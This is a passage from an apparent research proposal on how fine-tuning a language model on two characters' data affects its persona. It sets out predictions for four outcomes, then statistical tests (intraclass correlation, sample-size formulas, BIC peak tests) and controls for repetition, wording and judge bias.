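In half the runs, a cue in the user's message would indicate which character is about to answer. In the other runs, both characters would get the same questions without the cue. The cue should be something arbitrary, such as whether a date is written in words or figures, because that gives a single character no reason to answer differently. The runs without the cue would use random date formats. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* notes that a single persona may write formally at work and casually with friends while keeping the same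 values, so if the cue were a change from work to leisure, one character could look like two.

Most runs would interleave the two characters' conversations. Others would train on all of A's first and then all of B's, or the reverse. Sequential runs need care because earlier training can change how the effects of later training spread. When Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins without a system prompt, then trained the same behaviour under other prompts, the narrowness of the behaviour fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. In a sequential run, B might appear without its cue for a similar reason, even if the characters had not merged.

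Each setting needs several random seeds. With six seeds, all six comparisons would point in the same direction only one time in 32 if the mixed models and their controls did not really differ. Interleaved training at nine shares, with and without a cue, takes 108 runs. Sequential training in both orders at three of those shares adds 72, and six control models at each of the three add 18. The total of 198 is large but feasible with LoRA on a small model, given that Zhao and colleagues trained 120.

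### What each account predicts

Training could produce a blended persona, a persona mixture or a context split. It could also select whichever character wrote more of the data and drop the other, as in the single-author calculation. The table gives predictions for each of these four outcomes, with numbers for the case where A wrote 30% of the data. The correlations are between answers about two different trained preferences.

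| | Blended persona | Persona mixture | Context split | One persona wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two answers in one conversation | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 over all prompts, 0 among prompts with the same cue | 0 |
| Projections across conversations | One peak, between A and B | Two peaks, at A and B, once the answers have diverged | One peak for each cue, at A or B | One peak, at A or B |
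| A's answers as A's share grows | Steady rise | Straight line | Flat for each cue | Sudden jump |
| Changing the cue | No effect | No effect | Changes the character | No effect |
| Withheld preferences | In between in every conversation | Match the trained ones, conversation by conversation | Match the character the cue selects | Match the winner |

Each column describes a pure case. Without a planned cue in the data, a context split should appear only if the model has found an accidental one. Researchers can check for this by sampling each prompt 20 times. If some prompts always bring out A and others always B, the prompts contain an accidental cue.

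### Do the answers go together?

The most direct test is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in answers that comes from differences between conversations. For two answers per conversation, it is

ρ = (P₂ − p²) / (p(1 − p))

where p is the overall rate of A's answers and P₂ is the fraction of conversations in which both answers are A's. In the earlier example, p is 34%. P₂ is 11.6% for a blended persona, which makes ρ zero, and 25% for a mixture, which makes it (0.25 − 0.1156)/0.2244, or 0.60.

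The number of conversations needed to tell a rate p₀ from a rate p₁ is approximately

n = [(1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.28√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level, which limits false alarms to one in 20. The 1.28 is for 90% power, which means the test detects a real difference nine times out of ten. With rates of 11.6% and 25%, the numerator is 0.627 + 0.555, the denominator is 0.134, and n comes to about 77, so roughly 80 conversations would be enough.

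That assumes the researchers know the blended rate exactly. If they have to measure it in a control model, they need about 170 conversations from each model. The number needed also depends heavily on how distinct the characters are. If A gave its usual answer 70% of the time and B gave it 30% of the time, the two rates would be 17.6% and 21%, and telling them apart would take about 1,400 conversations.

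Asking more questions per conversation makes a mixture easier to tell from a blend. If each conversation has k answers, a correlation of ρ between them multiplies the variance in the number of A's answers by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. With ten answers, the mixture in the first example would have 6.4 times the variance of a blend. Even a mixture of the less distinct pair, with a ρ of 0.14, would have 2.2 times the variance.

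The researchers could also use the pattern of answers to infer which character is speaking. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) uses a model of this kind to infer which of a fixed set of personas best matches a person, and connects it to latent class analysis, a standard method for finding hidden groups in survey answers. Here there would be two groups. Three of A's answers and one of B's multiply the odds of A by 9³/9, or 81. This raises odds of 3 to 7 to about 35 to 1, so the probability that A is speaking is 97%. The researchers could label each conversation this way using the trained preferences, then look at the withheld preferences.

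Researchers should calculate the correlation ρ separately for each training run. Suppose every run ended with a single winner, A in some and B in others. Each model would have a correlation of zero, but pooling their conversations would produce a strong one and make it look as if every model contained both characters. Error bars also need to account for grouping, because answers from one conversation aren't independent. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), which projects answers to 50 neutral questions onto eight persona vectors, groups answers by question when it estimates uncertainty. In this experiment, the groups would be conversations within each run.

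### Looking for two peaks

Researchers could use activations to confirm that the two groups of conversations correspond to different internal states. But a second peak can appear only after the model has sampled some tokens, so they would have to record activations after a few answers, for example as the model begins its reply to the same final question in every conversation.

By then the transcripts contain different words, which alone could create two peaks in the activations. The control is to feed the same transcripts to a model trained on a single character with the same average. If that model's activations also form two peaks, the words are responsible.

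The researchers should fix the direction for the projection before they look at any mixed model. If they instead searched the mixed models for the direction that best separated the conversations, they could find two groups in pure noise. They can use the difference between the models trained only on A and only on B, measured on questions left out of the test. The earlier training on articles should be the same in every run. The direction may survive further training, since *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors from early in pretraining could still steer the finished OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open chat model. A straight direction may also miss a bend in the space, so geodesic distance from each single-character model would be a useful second measure.

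A common test for two peaks fits the data with one bell curve and then with two, and compares the fits using the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = m ln n − 2 ln L

Here m is the number of fitted parameters, n the number of conversations and L the likelihood of the data under the fit. A lower score is better. Fitting two curves takes five parameters and fitting one takes two, so with 200 conversations, adding the second curve lowers the score only if the improvement in fit outweighs an added penalty of 3 ln 200, or about 16.

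Two bell curves often fit a skewed distribution better than one, even when it has only one peak. *OSPD* (2026) compared the two fits on a model's uncertainty at each token. Using two curves improved the BIC by 842 for role-play, where the paper expected two groups, but also by 127 for maths and 53 for ordinary chat. Stronger evidence of two groups would be two peaks at positions fixed in advance by the single-character models, with heights that follow the mixing share.

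A single peak wouldn't refute a mixture either. Two equally common groups with the same spread merge into one peak unless their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. With the earlier gap of 3 between the averages and standard deviation of 10, two peaks would appear only after averaging more than 44 independent answers per conversation. A single central peak can also result from too little training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that adding ordinary chats to harmful data weakened the trace of fine-tuning in the activations, though some of it remained. Comparing copies of the model saved at several points during training would show whether the peak stays in the middle or later moves.

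Projections are correlational evidence, as Su and colleagues acknowledge about their persona vectors, but steering can add a causal test. If steering raises the share of A's answers from 34% to 50%, a mixture should produce more conversations with only A's answers, while a blended persona should give more of A's answers in every conversation. Bigelow and colleagues found that after many examples, the rate of a persona's answers was near its ceiling at every steering strength, so the test should use short conversations.

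### What the mixing curve can show

A straight line, a logistic curve and a threshold give these rates of A's answers if both ends are fixed at 10% and 90%:

| A's share of the data | Straight line | Logistic curve | Threshold at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 15% | 10% |
| 30% | 34% | 29% | 10% |
| 70% | 66% | 71% | 90% |
| 90% | 82% | 85% | 90% |

A mixture of personas in proportion to the data gives the straight line, and so does a blended persona that matches the average of its training answers. The logistic curve would result if the log odds of A's answers rose linearly with A's share of the data, as they do with steering strength in Bigelow and colleagues' formula.

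The first two curves are never more than 5 points apart. Distinguishing them at a share of 30% would take about 1,050 answers from separate conversations, and differences between training runs could easily be as large as the gap. The threshold is much easier to detect. So the mixing curve is good evidence on whether one persona wins, but it can't reliably show whether two have blended.

The comparison should use shares left out of the fit, since a curve with more parameters will always match the data it was fitted to at least as well as a simpler version of the same curve. Researchers should also plot each run separately, since an average could hide sudden switches that happen at slightly different shares in different runs. After a first round, they could test more shares where the rise was steepest.

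### Repetition, wording and judges

Models tend to repeat themselves, so even a single character's answers may be correlated. The main control is a model trained on one character who gives A's answers 34% of the time, independently on each question. Only a correlation above this model's would count as evidence of a mixture. The control needs the same amount of fine-tuning, because even harmless training can make a model's answers vary more when a question is repeated. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, about two thirds of the ratings that varied after secure-code training varied by only one point. A switch between characters should instead change several answers together.

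The control may not remove all repetition, because the control model learns from its training data that earlier answers don't predict later ones. The wording of the questions should therefore vary, so that A's answer is "yes" for half the preferences and "no" for the rest. A model that only repeats words will then give a mix of A's and B's answers.

A model could also learn separate links between pairs of preferences without representing a character. To test for this, researchers could leave one pair out of the training conversations. If trips and notebooks never come up together in training but the model's answers about them still agree in the test, something more general must connect them. The articles could supply that connection, so this result would show that the model had used what it knew about the characters, but not that fine-tuning had created them.

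Wording can affect activations too, so a role vector made with a system prompt partly reflects the words of the prompt. *Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026) asked several models to answer as five personas, and a classifier identified the persona 32% of the time, against 20% by chance. Personas were generally easier to identify in models whose answers stayed closer to the wording of the persona descriptions (a rank correlation of 0.80). Using directions from fine-tuned models that have no system prompt avoids this problem, but A and B may still differ in tone. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) assigns its 30 personas to groups to check whether a classifier relies on surface tone. For A and B, a language model could rewrite all the training answers in one neutral style.

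Most of the questions ask for a choice between two options, so a simple program can score them. Free-form answers need a judge, and judges can share a bias. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), which studied a different task, the choice of rating model alone accounted for 30% of the variance in scores. The dependability of the absolute scores rose from 0.11 for a single setup to 0.53 after averaging over all models, templates and formats. Other tasks are less sensitive to the choice of judge. In *MP-Bench* (2026), three judges from other model families re-scored 720 items, and their agreement with the original judge ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

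Judges can agree because they share a bias. If a judge reads a whole conversation, its impression of the first answer may also affect how it scores the second, which would make the scores correlate even if the underlying preferences don't. The judge should see each answer alone and in random order. Measuring the two preferences in different ways also helps, for instance one by a choice and the other by free-form advice. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) includes such cross-checks to rule out agreement that comes only from the shared method.

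The test conversations should use the same format as training. In *Character trained models can struggle to generalise*, a classifier that identified which of 11 personas had written a text scored 0.86 to 0.94 on chat answers, but only 0.29 to 0.55 on emails the same models wrote as agents. The conversations should also be short, since *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that assigned personas fade over long, goal-oriented conversations. Each cue needs a new conversation because earlier personas can affect later answers. In *Modeling Complex Behaviors* (2026), a model told to be closed to new experiences scored 1.0 on openness, but 2.3 when it had already played the opposite personality in the same conversation.

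Questions about the model's name or character need a separate score, because self-description and behaviour can have different directions. In *Personascope measuring how deeply LLMs adopt personas*, GPT-4.1 introduced itself as Voldemort in much the same way whether prompting, examples or fine-tuning had produced the persona, but its answers to questions about behaviour differed substantially. If the model gave A's name but showed B's preferences, counting only names would wrongly suggest an intact character. Another marker might be whether a reasoning model names a persona in its written reasoning, as o3-mini sometimes did in work by Wang and colleagues.

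### Results that would refute each account

If answers within a conversation were correlated far more strongly than in the single-character control, including answers on the withheld preferences, that would rule out a blended persona. Two peaks at the positions of A and B would strengthen the case against blending, but the correlation alone would be enough if it held when the wording changed and appeared in every run.

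The persona mixture account's prediction can fail just as clearly. If a model gives A's answers about a third of the time, and the correlation is no higher than in the control, A and B are not both intact. This result counts only if the test can detect a mixture when there is one. To check that, researchers can combine 30% of conversations from the model trained on A with 70% from the model trained on B, then run the same analysis on this artificial mixture. They can also try to build a blend by adding the two models' adapters at partial strength, using the kind of weight arithmetic in *Persona cartography charting language model personality*, though they would have to confirm that the result is a blend.

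The context-split account fails if the cue doesn't change the model's answers, even though it always indicated the speaker in training. One failed cue would not be enough, because the model might not have detected the date format. Training the model to name the format could show that it can detect it. The claim that one persona wins fails if individual runs, and not only their average, give A's answers at intermediate rates.

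Real models may combine these outcomes. If the cue for A brings out A in 80% of conversations and B in the rest, the model has learned a mixture inside a context split. Changing the cue then changes the proportions of A and B, but with the cue fixed, answers within a conversation still have a correlation of 0.53, compared with zero in a pure split.

Under partial blending, the model might keep two characters that have moved towards each other, so that one gives A's usual answer 76% of the time and the other 16%. With A's share at 30%, the average is still 34%, but the correlation falls from 0.60 to 0.34 and the peaks move closer together. A model that writes as a complete blend in half its conversations, and as A or B in the other half, would have almost the same correlation, at 0.30. To tell these two cases apart, researchers would need about ten answers per conversation and enough conversations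 to see whether the counts form two groups or three.

Some preferences could also blend while others stay tied to a character. The average correlation would again be intermediate, but checking each pair separately would show strong correlations among some preferences and none among the rest. Whether the model has one persona or two would then depend on the trait.
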